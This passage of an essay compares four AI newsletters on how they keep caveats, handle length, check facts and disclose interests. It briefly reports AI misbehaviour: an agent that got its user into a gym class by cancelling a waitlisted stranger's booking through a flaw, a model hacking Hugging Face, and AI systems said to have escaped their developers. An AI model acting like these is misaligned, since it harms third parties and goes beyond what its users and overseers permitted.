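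An exact quotation can also lose important context. Mowshowitz quoted Ajeya Cotra, with "(METR)" after the name, as writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The quotation leaves out a note at the start of the post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which says that Cotra hadn't worked on the report or seen the unredacted version, and wasn't speaking for METR. A careful reader could guess from the quoted phrases "my colleagues at METR" and "my reading" that this was one employee's view, but a hurried reader could easily take it for METR's official finding.

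Doubts can also fade when a writer returns to a finding. In the next issue of Transformer Weekly, on 20 November, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) used METR's report to begin an argument against giving up on AI laws. Their piece, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, described the report as "suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's AI development". "Suggesting" keeps a little of the doubt, but the description leaves out the size of the estimate and the kind of task it covers. A short hedge can survive such compression. The day before, in *AI #195* (2026), Mowshowitz added "We also might not" after writing that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year.

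### The reports about Jensen Huang in three newsletters

Three of the newsletters differed in how firmly they stated allegations about Nvidia's Jensen Huang. On 30 October, before Huang resigned, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that President Trump "was reportedly briefed" that Huang was a target of Chinese intelligence. On 12 November, in the introduction to his digest, Mowshowitz wrote of Huang "having an affair with a Chinese spy". On 24 November, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that Huang had resigned over "reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy".

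Some of the difference arises because Transformer was covering an earlier stage of the story. But the AI Safety Newsletter's editors, writing after Mowshowitz, attributed the affair to reports and called the person "suspected", while he stated both as facts. He also repeated the claim in a section heading and titled the issue "Spy Versus Guy". Someone who read only his title and contents list would think the spying was established.

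Transformer's editors were careful in the bullet but less careful in the same issue's subtitle, "Trump ignores Nvidia espionage plot", which drops the word "reportedly" and turns an attempt to target Huang into a "plot". Subtitles have little room, but they are the part that most people see.

### Declared opinion

Transformer is unusual among the four in having a formal statement of its opinions. Its *Editorial standards and ethics*, last updated in September 2025, sets out the "core views" about transformative AI that shape its coverage. It also calls "deep uncertainty" the only correct response to the current state of AI, promises a range of perspectives and says that staff members don't agree on everything. Hashim was blunter in the post that launched Transformer, where he called it "unashamedly opinionated" and said he didn't believe in hiding his opinions for the sake of "objectivity".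 He also wrote that AI needs regulation, which isn't one of the publication's core views.

The case for declaring opinions is that every editor has some, and readers can allow for the ones they know about. A reader who knows that Hashim favours regulation will look harder at his claim that opposing it is bad politics, but might not think to question a neutral-sounding report by a writer with the same opinion.

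The argument against this approach is that the editors settle an important premise before they start reporting. If they approach every story assuming that AI may soon transform society, they give less attention to whether it will than to what to do about it. In his March article, for example, Hashim wrote that it was certain that "once a takeoff starts, there will be no time left to think." That is a reason to plan now, but a weak one for someone who doubts that a takeoff is coming. Readers who know his opinion can allow for it when they read what he wrote, but they still can't tell which facts he left out.

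This objection would be stronger if the stated premise were bolder, but the core views refer only to a "non-negligible chance", which many sceptics could accept. Transformer has also published *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the design of METR's best-known benchmark, even though that benchmark's results support the premise.

A more practical weakness is that the statement can lag behind the editors' more recent writing. It refers to the chance of transformative AI "in the coming decades". In the 20 November issue, Hashim and colleagues discussed the possibility that AI could train its own successor as early as the following summer, though they attributed that date to others. A reader who relied on the 2025 statement would underestimate how urgent the writers now consider the matter.

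### Faults to look for

A lost caveat is hard to notice because nothing in the summary shows that it is missing. One clue is a striking figure or date with no condition attached. Mowshowitz wrote that a "naive extrapolation" put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Three days earlier, Cotra had made a similar extrapolation to superintelligence, but only "if acceleration compounds", meaning that each gain in speed brings further gains. The word "naive" marks the estimate as crude but, unlike Cotra's condition, doesn't specify what would have to be true for it to hold.

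Another fault is to quote opponents only to rebut them. A writer who never concedes anything to the other side may not be looking for its best arguments. In the September big story, Hashim and colleagues began with Trump's claim of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, then answered it with their own verdict and a series of polls. Trump did write this, and as president he is an obvious person to quote, but a capitalized outburst is easier to answer than the best case against AI regulation. Six weeks later, Hashim and colleagues handled a disagreement better. AI safety groups said that AI was a big issue in the midterms, and industry-backed groups said it wasn't. The editors conceded that the industry groups were right on one point, since under 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll had named AI or data centers as their most important issue.

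Headings can state an opinion before readers see the evidence, especially when they are jokes. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz listed items on AI law under "The Quest for Sane Regulations" and summed up his section on fakes as "The battle over deepfakes was entirely lost." He also linked to his reply to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, under a title saying that the essay "Seems Deeply Confused". Regular readers can allow for his style, and an obvious joke is easy to recognize as opinion. It can be harder to notice when a serious heading is misleading. Hiscott and Hendrycks put their doubts about AI's effect on the elections to Congress under the heading "US Voters Reject Data Centers in Midterms", which fits the local ballot measures against data centers but not the races for Congress.

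Finally, a writer may present a new result as a prediction come true. Mowshowitz called METR's main finding "what has been obviously happening" and added that people who were changing their minds a great deal must have made a mistake earlier. As some evidence that the result was foreseeable, he noted that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before. But he also mentioned that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the result can't have been obvious to all well-informed people. Mowshowitz wrote that he had already made his own major updates, but he didn't give an earlier figure of his own. Clark's forecast of 60% or more by the end of 2028 is easier to check, because he published it with a definition and a deadline.

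## How long the issues are and how readers get through them

Newsletters that keep a source's caveats and exact words need more space, and Mowshowitz's weekly digest is by far the longest. *AI #181*, from 13 August 2026, has about 90,000 characters, or roughly 15,000 to 16,000 words, and takes a little over an hour to read at 240 words a minute, a typical adult speed. *AI #183*, from two weeks later, is about 2,000 words longer, although that count may include some readers' comments.

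Mowshowitz publishes more than the weekly digest. In *Who I Follow*, a guide to AI sources on the discussion site LessWrong, another newsletter writer counted 11 posts by him in the first half of April 2026. They totaled about 97,000 words, which the writer compared to the length of a novel.

| What Mowshowitz published | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| *AI #181* | 15,000–16,000 | 63–67 minutes |
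| *AI #183* | 17,000–18,000 | 71–75 minutes |
| Average post, first half of April 2026 | 8,800 | 37 minutes |
| One week at April's rate | 45,000 | 3 hours 9 minutes |
| All 11 posts, first half of April 2026 | 97,000 | 6 hours 44 minutes |

This is a small sample, and April was a busy month because Anthropic announced new models. But the figure for *AI #181* probably isn't inflated by the news, since Mowshowitz described the seven days it covered as "what now passes for a quiet week". The reading times assume a steady pace and no clicking on links, so anyone who slows down for technical passages or checks the originals will need longer.

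The other three newsletters should take far less time to read, mainly because they cover less. Readers can estimate the reading time of any issue by allowing about four minutes per thousand words.

### Why Mowshowitz writes at length

Much of the length comes from trying to cover nearly everything. *AI #181* has 28 sections, on subjects from travel advice to Congress's questions about AI hacking. The average section is about 550 words and takes a little over two minutes to read.

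He also uses space to argue about the news. One item in *AI #181* concerns a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a popular gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the first person on the waiting list and moved the man up. Transformer could report this in a sentence, but Mowshowitz wrote more than 500 words about it, mostly to reject the idea that the agent was "aligned to the user" because it had done what he asked.

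He compared it to an AI that gets its owner a paperclip by murdering a neighbor. He also quoted a ranking of what an assistant might do when it lacks a password for a task. Finding a legitimate way in or asking the boss came first, then giving up, with stealing the password near the bottom. He wrote that the agent should have told the man it could only move him up by cancelling someone else's place. A reader of the one-sentence version might see only a badly built booking system and miss the disagreement, explained in the longer version, about what it means for an AI to do what people want.

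Other passages are harder to defend. In the same issue, he wrote roughly 270 words on whether Claude builds too few military units in the strategy game Civilization V, and concluded that the finding would mean more in a game that rewarded aggression. This interests people who play the game, but most other readers would lose little by skipping it.

Another reason for the length is how Mowshowitz works. He finds short pieces much more work per word, and often more work in total, because he struggles over every word of a 500- to 800-word article. The journalist Timothy Lee has the opposite experience, and thinks a good 2,000-word piece takes much more than four times the work of a good 500-word one. They are probably comparing different things, since Lee seems to mean a long piece edited as carefully as a short one, and Mowshowitz agrees that writing a whole book that precisely would take forever.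 Mowshowitz's weekly posts don't aim for that standard. In a post about writing, he said he keeps his worrying for essays with a clear thesis, while the weekly posts are more like "clocking in". He also works out what he thinks as he writes, and would rather restart a bad passage than revise it.

He thinks a post should be either as short as possible or complete. Once a post is long, leaving something out saves readers little time and may remove the part somebody needed. He therefore includes some passages that he expects many people to skip. These give the evidence or reasoning for a claim, so that he and others can link to them later. A newspaper editor would cut much of this, but a blog has no page limit.

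Mowshowitz also thinks his ideas spread mostly when other people quote or repackage them. If so, a post can be useful even if few people finish it, as long as someone who will pass on its ideas reads the relevant part. This is a better defense of long reference posts than of a weekly digest, which many people open to find out what happened.

### The case for shorter issues

Leaving an issue long saves the writer time but takes up more of the reader's. Cutting 5,000 words from *AI #181* would save about 21 minutes for each person who reads all of it, or nearly 350 hours for every thousand such readers. Even if the cuts took Mowshowitz a full day, they would save readers as a group far more time than he spent.

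Readers want different things cut, which weakens this argument. Someone who works on computer security may need the items on hacking and have no use for those on writing, while a novelist may want the reverse. A cut also saves no time for people who would have skipped the passage anyway. Editing therefore helps most where nearly everyone would want the same cut, as with repetition or a long quotation that makes one small point.

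Even readers who admire Mowshowitz complain about the length. In *Who I Follow*, from about April 2026, the newsletter writer would choose Mowshowitz if limited to a single source, but calls his output "staggeringly prolific" and a "huge downside". The writer reads all of it anyway, but recommends that other people skim for the interesting parts. The writer spends several hours a day keeping up with AI, so a reader with less time would probably find the length a bigger problem.

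The same guide's writer reads everything by Mowshowitz but still finds that Transformer often includes news missing from many of the other sources on the list. This is a reason to doubt that a long digest can replace the others, since longer coverage of each story doesn't guarantee coverage of more stories.

Mowshowitz accepts some of the criticism. In *AI #161 Part 1*, from March 2026, he told readers they shouldn't necessarily read his very long response to the book *Open Socrates* in its current form. He hoped eventually to keep the valuable parts and "take the time to write a short letter". In *AI #183*, from August, he described a "new direction" of more focused and polished posts. He had moved three discussions out of that issue, though it was still longer than *AI #181*.

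Short items have drawbacks too, because they leave little room for evidence or doubt. Transformer's editors can fit a bill, a lawsuit and a new model into three sentences, but their bullet on METR's report left out the report's main caveat, which would have taken only a few more words. An editor who writes one sentence per item has to choose words more carefully than a blogger who can add another paragraph.

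Mowshowitz has another argument for long articles, based on his own inbox. He can discard a bad article in a minute and spend an hour on a good one, so he doesn't mind if half of those he receives are no use to him. With posts on X, however, deciding whether one is worth reading takes almost as long as reading it. A digest issue takes an hour to read, but its sections average two minutes, so by this reasoning readers would waste much of their time if they had to start each section to find out whether they wanted it.

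### Finding a way through a long issue

Mowshowitz solves most of this problem with a table of contents near the top of each weekly post, with every heading linked to its section. In *AI #156 Part 2*, he reminded readers that bold headings are his "top picks" and that italics mean "highly skippable". Italics often mark arguments he felt he had to answer. In *AI #181*, he wrote that he had to engage with several statements that week but that his readers didn't have to.

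*AI #195* shows how much this can help. Of its 30 headings, five are bold and one is italic. If its sections are about as long as those in *AI #181*, the five bold ones take about 12 minutes to read, though the sections he considers important may well be longer than average. Three of the five are in the last third of the issue, so someone who starts at the top and stops halfway would miss most of what he recommends, including the sections on AI companies' lack of a plan and a case of AI misbehavior.

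Most headings in that issue also have a short note, and some notes are more useful than others. The one for "Show Me the Money" states the news: "Anthropic has an IPO today". The note for "On Your Marks", his section on benchmarks, lists three subjects. But the note for "The Hackening" is a joke about companies insisting that they haven't suffered a cyberattack, and only readers who have followed the story would understand it. A week earlier, *AI #194* had no notes beside its headings and no headings in bold, so new readers had to guess what "It's a Secret to Everyone" was about.

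The introduction is another quick way to see what an issue covers, but its length varies just as much. The one in *AI #194* names the main stories in fewer than 80 words, which is enough for people who only want to know whether to read on. The introduction to *AI #197* runs to nearly 800 words, or more than three minutes of reading, and works as a small digest in itself, with opinions on new models, advice to upgrade cryptography and a preview of the next day's post.

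Mowshowitz has said he still needs to work on putting a post's main point in its opening or closing. The introduction to *AI #181* does this well. He begins with an OpenAI model hacking Hugging Face, calls it "the thing that matters" and links to a shorter explanation for newcomers. A separate post gives more detail.

He sometimes splits a weekly issue in two, as with issue 132 in September 2025 and issues 156 and 161 in early 2026. The division seems to follow his usual order. *AI #161 Part 1* opens with everyday uses of AI, while *AI #132 Part 2* and *AI #156 Part 2* contain sections on regulation, public argument and the difficulty of controlling AI. Each part is easier to finish, but the total length is the same, and readers who open only the first part may miss much of the safety coverage.

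Moving a subject into its own post shortens the digest. In January 2026, news about Claude Code and Cowork, two Anthropic products, made up a large part of the week's items. In *AI #151*, Mowshowitz said he would cover them separately for the time being. This helped readers who didn't use the products and gave those who did their own post.

The drawback is that a digest can omit the week's most important story. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, two days before *AI #172* came out. Mowshowitz called the release the "main event" but devoted the issue to other news and promised to start on the new model the next day. He also put off discussing an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, because he hadn't yet had time to read it. Waiting probably improved his coverage, but anyone who read only the weekly post learned little about the release.

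Mowshowitz's own time is limited too. He wrote *AI #197* after returning to a seven-day working week, and said he was "still behind". He left a paper from the Center for AI Safety for the following week and planned to cover the cryptography story once it was clearer. He saves time by cutting back on other subjects. He wrote that *Monthly Roundup #48* (2026), which collects news unrelated to AI, had less in it than usual, partly because of his "extensive triage", and that in many ways this was good. LessWrong still estimates that it takes 18 minutes to read.

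People can also have a phone read any of these newsletters aloud when they can't read, such as while driving to work, but listening is slower. At 150 words a minute, a common narration speed, *AI #181* would last about an hour and three-quarters. Without visual cues, listeners can't easily jump between sections and may not notice where a quotation ends and Mowshowitz's reply begins.

### What fits in half an hour, two hours or a day

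In November 2026, Mowshowitz went to Washington for a conference called The Takeoff, to give a talk on how to keep up with AI with limited time. *AI #195*, published the following week, lists "My slides", probably from that talk, under "The Week in Audio".

The word counts allow a rough plan for three kinds of reader.

| Time each week | Words at 240 a minute | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7,200 | Mowshowitz's introduction, contents list and five average sections, with about 13 minutes left for another newsletter |
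| 2 hours | 28,800 | One full weekly digest by Mowshowitz, with 45 to 57 minutes left |
| 8 hours | 115,200 | Everything Mowshowitz publishes in a week at April's rate, with nearly 5 hours left |

A reader with half an hour can't finish his weekly post. Reading from the top would cover less than half of *AI #181* and use up the time on product updates and benchmarks, so it is better to read the introduction and the recommended sections. Those take about 17 minutes, which leaves 13 minutes for about 3,100 words from somewhere else, such as Transformer's opening items and big story. In weeks when the AI Safety Newsletter comes out, a beginner might do better to read that first, because it assumes the least knowledge.

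A reader with two hours can finish Mowshowitz's whole weekly post, but it may not be worth reading it all. The newsletters rarely have the same main stories, so the tenth section of one will often add less than the first page of another. The reader could start with the three shorter newsletters, then use Mowshowitz's contents list to find subjects they left out or covered too briefly. Someone who mainly wants his arguments might reasonably start with his post instead.

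Some people who work on AI policy or write about AI need a full day a week for this reading. At April's rate, reading all of Mowshowitz's posts would take a little over three hours. The remaining time, nearly five hours, would cover the other three newsletters and the papers, reports and speeches behind the most important items. Digests can save a good deal of time on these sources. In *AI #181*, Mowshowitz worked through 6,000 words by Mark Zuckerberg, which would take 25 minutes to read in full. His section on them can help readers decide whether to read the original.

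## Checking facts, correcting errors and disclosing interests

Most people read a digest to avoid opening the original sources, so they seldom catch its mistakes. They depend on the writer to check facts, admit errors and disclose any stake in a story.

### What the writers promise

On the "about" page of Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz writes that he "cannot do full fact checking on everything", because he publishes quickly, checking is expensive and he wants to keep the blog free. He expects some errors and isn't sure whether he makes too many or too few. Too few would presumably mean he was spending too long on checking.

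Instead, he tries to show how much he trusts the source of each item. If a claim seems doubtful enough, he says so explicitly or leaves it out. He failed to do this in November, when he called the person at the center of the Jensen Huang reports a Chinese spy without expressing any doubt.

The editors of Transformer promise "rigorous fact-checking" of everything they publish but don't describe how they do it. Reporters sometimes go back to a source to confirm a statement or technical detail. They consider only factual changes and don't send drafts to the people they quote.

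| | Mowshowitz | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Partial, with doubts about sources noted | "Rigorous", for everything |
| Errors on the website | Fixes them, but doesn't promise to mark the change | Adds a note saying what changed and when, except for typos |
| Errors in emails | Can run a correction in a later post if the person affected wants one | Repeats significant corrections in a later issue |
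| Notice before criticism | Not promised | Always |
| Confidentiality | Sources may ask for it afterwards | Source and reporter agree on it beforehand |

The other two newsletters offer much less. Import AI's "about" page gives Clark's work history and an email address but no rules on corrections, sources or conflicts of interest. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter has no corrections or ethics page in its menu. These omissions don't prove that the work is careless, but a reader who spots an error has no published policy to cite.

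### Correcting an email

After a newsletter goes out, the writer can correct an error on the web page but not in the emails subscribers have already received, so the error is still there when someone later searches for the email or forwards it. Mowshowitz says corrections after posting are common and suggests that people who want the most accurate version click through to the website, but someone who has already read the email has little reason to do that.

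Errors can also survive in other versions of a newsletter, so a full correction would have to reach them all. Mowshowitz publishes on both Substack and WordPress, and lets anyone republish his posts online with his name and a link. The AI Safety Newsletter also comes out as a podcast.

Published corrections from any of the four newsletters are hard to find. In Mowshowitz's case, this may be because he can fix a web page without marking the change, so readers can't count his corrections or learn what kinds of mistakes he tends to make. Readers could count Transformer's corrections from its labeled notes.

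Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 shows how slowly a correction can spread. On 20 November, Hashim and colleagues put the company's valuation at $1.3 trillion. Four days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks put it at $1.5 trillion in the AI Safety Newsletter. A reader can check the two figures with arithmetic. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed their first day at $97.17, about 17% higher (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts the company's value at that close at about $1.76 trillion. Dividing $1.76 trillion by 1.17 gives about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which matches Hiscott and Hendrycks's figure.

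Transformer's figure may not be a mistake. At $83 a share, $1.3 trillion implies about 15.7 billion shares, and $1.5 trillion implies about 18.1 billion. Valuations often differ because not everyone counts shares that a company has promised to employees but not yet issued. But Transformer put the figure among the three items at the top of the issue, with no explanation beside it.

If the editors decided a correction was needed, their rules would require a note on the web page and, for a significant error, a notice in a later issue. But they had already told readers they were skipping a week for Thanksgiving, and the next issue was due on 4 December. People who read only the weekly email would have waited two weeks for the notice.

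### Confidential sources and the right to reply

At Transformer, a conversation is on the record unless the source and the reporter agree otherwise in advance. Reporters may quote a conversation "on background" without naming the speaker. They can use what they hear off the record only if they also learn it elsewhere. They promise never to describe a company's press officer as "a source familiar", and they don't let sources approve their quotations.

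Mowshowitz describes his rules as friendlier to sources. People can ask him for confidentiality after they have spoken, although he won't remove what he has already published. If he thinks someone should have asked for confidentiality, he checks with them. He tries not to reveal secrets through what he declines to discuss. He also tries to stop mentioning people who ask him to, unless they are too closely involved in events.

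These rules probably help him learn more, since an employee of an AI company may talk freely to someone who won't take advantage of a slip. But they also let a source take back a damaging admission before it appears, without readers ever knowing. This matters less for his digest than it would for investigative reporting, because he works mostly from published material. He has also signed confidentiality agreements, but says none of them would stop him from revealing that the agreement exists.

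Transformer's editors promise to put their claims to the person or company they are criticizing before publication and to reflect the response fairly, while Mowshowitz invites anyone who thinks he has misdescribed them to contact him, which may happen only after he has published.

This happened in October 2026, when someone gave the press a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Mowshowitz criticized the draft on Saturday 17 October, and Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded publicly. By the following Tuesday, Mowshowitz (2026) had quoted the response at length and answered it piece by piece in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

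Cimino wrote that Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few offices, and that it didn't include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz answered that when a company circulates a bill, it is showing what it is asking for. He concluded that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he found unacceptable.

Tuesday's readers could compare the two positions in each side's own words, which is more than most news articles offer. But anyone who read only Saturday's post missed Cimino's explanation. Asking Cimino for comment before publishing that post might have produced the explanation in time to include it.

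### Employers, funders and other interests

Clark has the largest known financial interest of any of these writers. He co-founded Anthropic, and his personal website has listed him as the company's head of policy. *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he joined the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in September 2026 with a fortune of $15.5 billion. If nearly all of that is Anthropic stock, as is likely, each 1% change in the company's value changes his wealth by about $150 million. Import AI's "about" page discloses his role at the company but not the size of his stake.

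Transformer's staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover or in funds that specialize in AI, though they may own broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly. Freelancers don't have to follow the investment rules but must tell their editor about possible conflicts. The disclosure rules cover romantic and financial relationships but explicitly exclude friendships. This is a real gap, because friendships between reporters and sources are more likely than marriages in a field as small as AI safety.

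Most of Transformer's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, has other funders too. Transformer's editors say funders don't choose stories or see them in advance, and promise to disclose the relationship whenever they report on a funder. Coefficient's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which Transformer covers nearly every week.

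Mowshowitz depends less on any one funder. His paid subscriptions give readers nothing extra, so they are effectively donations. He also consults for $1,000 an hour, or $500 for some noncommercial projects, and people can hire him to write a post. He says a post usually takes him three hours if he already knows what he wants to say, so it would cost $3,000 at the full rate. He refuses work that he thinks would do more harm than good. However, his "about" page has no promise to label commissioned posts and no information on whether he owns shares in AI companies. Transformer's editors, by contrast, refuse all payment from companies for coverage.

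Mowshowitz has also published long guides near the end of the year that advise donors on which nonprofits to support. Some of these nonprofits work on AI safety and appear in his digest as news. He presumably recommends them because he thinks well of their work, so the advice may reflect his opinions more than any hidden motive. But the advice gives the nonprofits a reason to want his approval.

The Center for AI Safety uses its newsletter partly to promote its other work. *AI Safety Newsletter #66* opened with an appeal for donations, and *AI Safety Newsletter #69* advertised jobs at the center, including one for an editor to help "shape how the world understands this fast-moving field". Readers can easily recognize advertisements like these.

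The center's interest is harder to allow for when it reports on its own research. In *AISN #74*, from June 2026, the Center for AI Safety covered its new paper on "AI betrayal", the risk of enemies turning an organization's AI systems against it. The paper argues that fear of betrayal might discourage reckless use of AI. The center states plainly that it published the paper, but it presents the argument in firm statements, such as that developers "cannot reliably defend" against betrayal, and quotes no one who disagrees. The one outside study it links to supports the paper.

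The same issue covered Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI much more critically. The item linked to commentators who said the Pope had avoided hard questions, to criticism of Anthropic's part in the launch, and to evidence that AI had helped with the writing. The center's staff clearly know how to find critics, but they scrutinized their own document much less.

### The center reports on its own campaign

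*AISN #86*, from 24 November 2026, is a more serious case because the center was reporting on its own attack on a company. Six days earlier, just before Anthropic's share sale, a group of public figures released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It also said Anthropic had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that served its own interests.

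The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Many have no connection with the center, so the statement isn't just one organization's complaint. But the organizer still matters, because it usually chooses the target and the timing. The accounts published that week differ greatly on the center's role.

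| Account | Date | How it describes the center's part |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's announcement | 18 November | The center "joined" a coalition in signing |
| Website of *The MisAnthropic Statement* | 18 November | No organizer named, but the contact addresses belong to the center |
| Constantin | 19 November | The center organized it |
| Hashim and colleagues | 20 November | Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, is "one of its signatories" |
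| Hiscott and Hendrycks | 24 November | "led by CAIS" |

The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), gives the weakest impression of the center's role. Constantin (2026) named the center as the organizer by the next day, in *'Not a safe AI company'*. Hiscott and Hendrycks were therefore more open with their subscribers than the center was with the press, and more open than Transformer's editors.

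They put the disclosure in the second paragraph of the item, where people who read the whole item will see it but people who skim may not. The headline, "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public", leaves out who made the accusation, and the introduction mentions only "a public statement". Someone who read no further could think the newsletter was reporting other people's criticism. "We Accuse Anthropic of Recklessness" would have been more accurate, though odder as a headline.

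The item's wording treats the center's charges as established. A fair account would include both Anthropic's defense, which was already easy to find, and the reason to doubt it. When a researcher resigned in September and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson told reporters that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or strengthen its safeguards. This only partly answers the center, which also charges that Anthropic weakened that policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause even if competitors did not.

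Regular subscribers would have seen more balanced coverage of Anthropic over the year than this one item. *AISN #75*, from June, reported Anthropic's call for the industry to have an option to slow down or pause. Issue #69 covered the company's removal of a core safety commitment, months before the center included this among its charges.

Transformer's promise of a right to reply is weak in that it applies when Transformer's own writers criticize a company, but doesn't clearly cover criticism quoted from others. Hashim and colleagues put the statement in "The Discourse", a section that collects quotations from other people. The section did include some of the argument inside Anthropic, with a report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff to stop listening to outside activists and that the company could pace itself.

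On some points, Mowshowitz has criticized Anthropic as sharply as the center has, but he includes more of the case in its favor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the company for taking bold stands despite real harm to itself, and for a safety culture he considers relatively strong but still inadequate. He says a reader's verdict should depend on how hard the problems are. If careful work by people who care about safety can solve them, Anthropic looks good, but if they are much harder than that, the outlook is "rather grim for everyone". Unlike a list of charges, this explains why informed people disagree about Anthropic.

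### Clark on Anthropic and its rivals

Clark's interest in Anthropic affects more than the items that name the company. One example is his speech in Bangkok on 17 October, which filled *Import AI 477*. According to 凤凰网, he told his audience that one human scientist might soon lead hundreds or thousands of AI scientists, and that the world, which has about ten million researchers today, could one day have a billion virtual ones. By 27 October, Anthropic had filed the papers for its share sale.

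Clark probably believes all of this, since he has written about AI's effect on science all year, and he acknowledged his own role in the introduction. But his forecast that AI will multiply the world's scientists is still good news for a company about to sell shares, and so is his estimate that AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The center's first charge against Anthropic was that the company warned of this danger while presenting it to investors as an advantage.

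Critics have found self-interest in Clark's warnings too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to one of Clark's blog posts by accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening people to get laws that would hold back its smaller competitors. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* also quotes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". If hopeful forecasts count as advertising to investors and worried ones count as lobbying, nothing Clark writes about AI could clear him of self-interest.

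A better test is whether Clark treats bad news about Anthropic as he treats bad news about its rivals. The AI Safety Newsletter's headline on 4 August reported that AI systems had escaped from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Clark returned to the subject on 31 August with a long item about OpenAI's agents. This may have been because two new technical reports on the OpenAI incident had just appeared. One item can't settle the matter, but a reader who compared a year of such items could learn whether he is more lenient towards his own company.

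### What insiders know

People with a stake in AI often know more about it than detached observers do. Clark has worked at two leading AI companies and can probably tell an important result from a minor one faster than most journalists. His job is public knowledge, so readers can discount his opinions accordingly. The center knows better than anyone why it organized the statement.

But inside knowledge can be hard to check. After the statement came out, Hendrycks wrote that many AI safety groups had privately agreed with it but were afraid to sign because they might lose relationships or future funding. Only someone who had asked them could report this. If true, this is important news about how much influence Anthropic has over its critics. But readers have only Hendrycks's word for it, because he named none of the groups, and he had an obvious reason to make support for the statement look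 wider than the list of signatures.

Like other insiders, Clark also can't freely publish what he learns at work, so his subscribers benefit from his judgment but may not see the facts behind it. Knowing who employs him helps them weigh the items he includes, but doesn't tell them what he left out. Many may never see the disclosure on the "about" page, because only the issue arrives by email. A short note beside each item about Anthropic or a competitor would reach everyone who reads the item.

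Reporters without a stake can learn a lot by asking. For her article on Anthropic, which came out four days after *AISN #86*, Nolan spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. She quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". She also quoted an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that an AI developer can be careful and still succeed commercially.

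## Using AI to edit, write or replace a digest

Checking facts and interviewing people take time, and digest writers now give some of their other work to AI.

In November 2025, Mowshowitz used almost no AI to write. He had found that it confidently made awful suggestions, and he worried that it would make his prose sound like everyone else's. He used it much more for the work around the writing. One AI tool searched his old posts to check whether he had already covered a subject, and another extracted quotable text from images. He also asked chatbots to trace sources and check facts. An AI model had written him a browser extension that builds each post's table of contents, fills in many links, copies the post to his second site and tidies the capitalization of quotations. Software therefore makes some of the unmarked edits that his "about" page warns readers about.

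By August 2026 he had changed his mind about editing. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast interview recorded that month, he said he now gives finished posts to one of Anthropic's Claude models, usually Fable. He asks for a list of typos, conceptual errors, facts to check, weak or missing passages, and disagreements with what he wrote. One reader told him it was strange to see his posts without typos.

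The posts are better but take about half an hour longer, half of it spent waiting for the model and half making changes. He also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a second editor, but dropped it because when it flagged an error with 99% confidence, it was wrong at least half the time. Such false alarms take time because the writer has to investigate each one before dismissing it.

He skipped the check for one post that week because speed mattered a lot, and was glad he did. But writers are especially likely to get facts wrong in fast-moving stories, so the check may be missing when readers most need it. His unqualified "Chinese spy" claim still reached readers in the digest of 12 November 2026, so either he skipped the check, the model missed the claim, or he overruled the model.

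Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a blog and newsletter about AI, also uses Claude as a proofreader. He had written that the kākāpō, a New Zealand parrot, had produced no chicks for four years because of a lack of fruiting rimu trees. Claude pointed out that the birds breed only when the trees fruit in large numbers at once. A spell-checker would not catch this error, and few human proofreaders would know enough about kākāpō to notice it.

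AI can also help a writer remember old stories. Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, described in *Claude Code for writers* how Claude made 818 past issues searchable in less than half an hour. His later article *An LLM wiki changed how I work* describes a set of more than 1,440 linked pages that AI builds from his archive and the stories he saves each morning. He used it to follow the Hugging Face hack as details emerged over several weeks, but opened the original sources before repeating anything. The system needs constant repairs. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which makes the tools he used to build the system.

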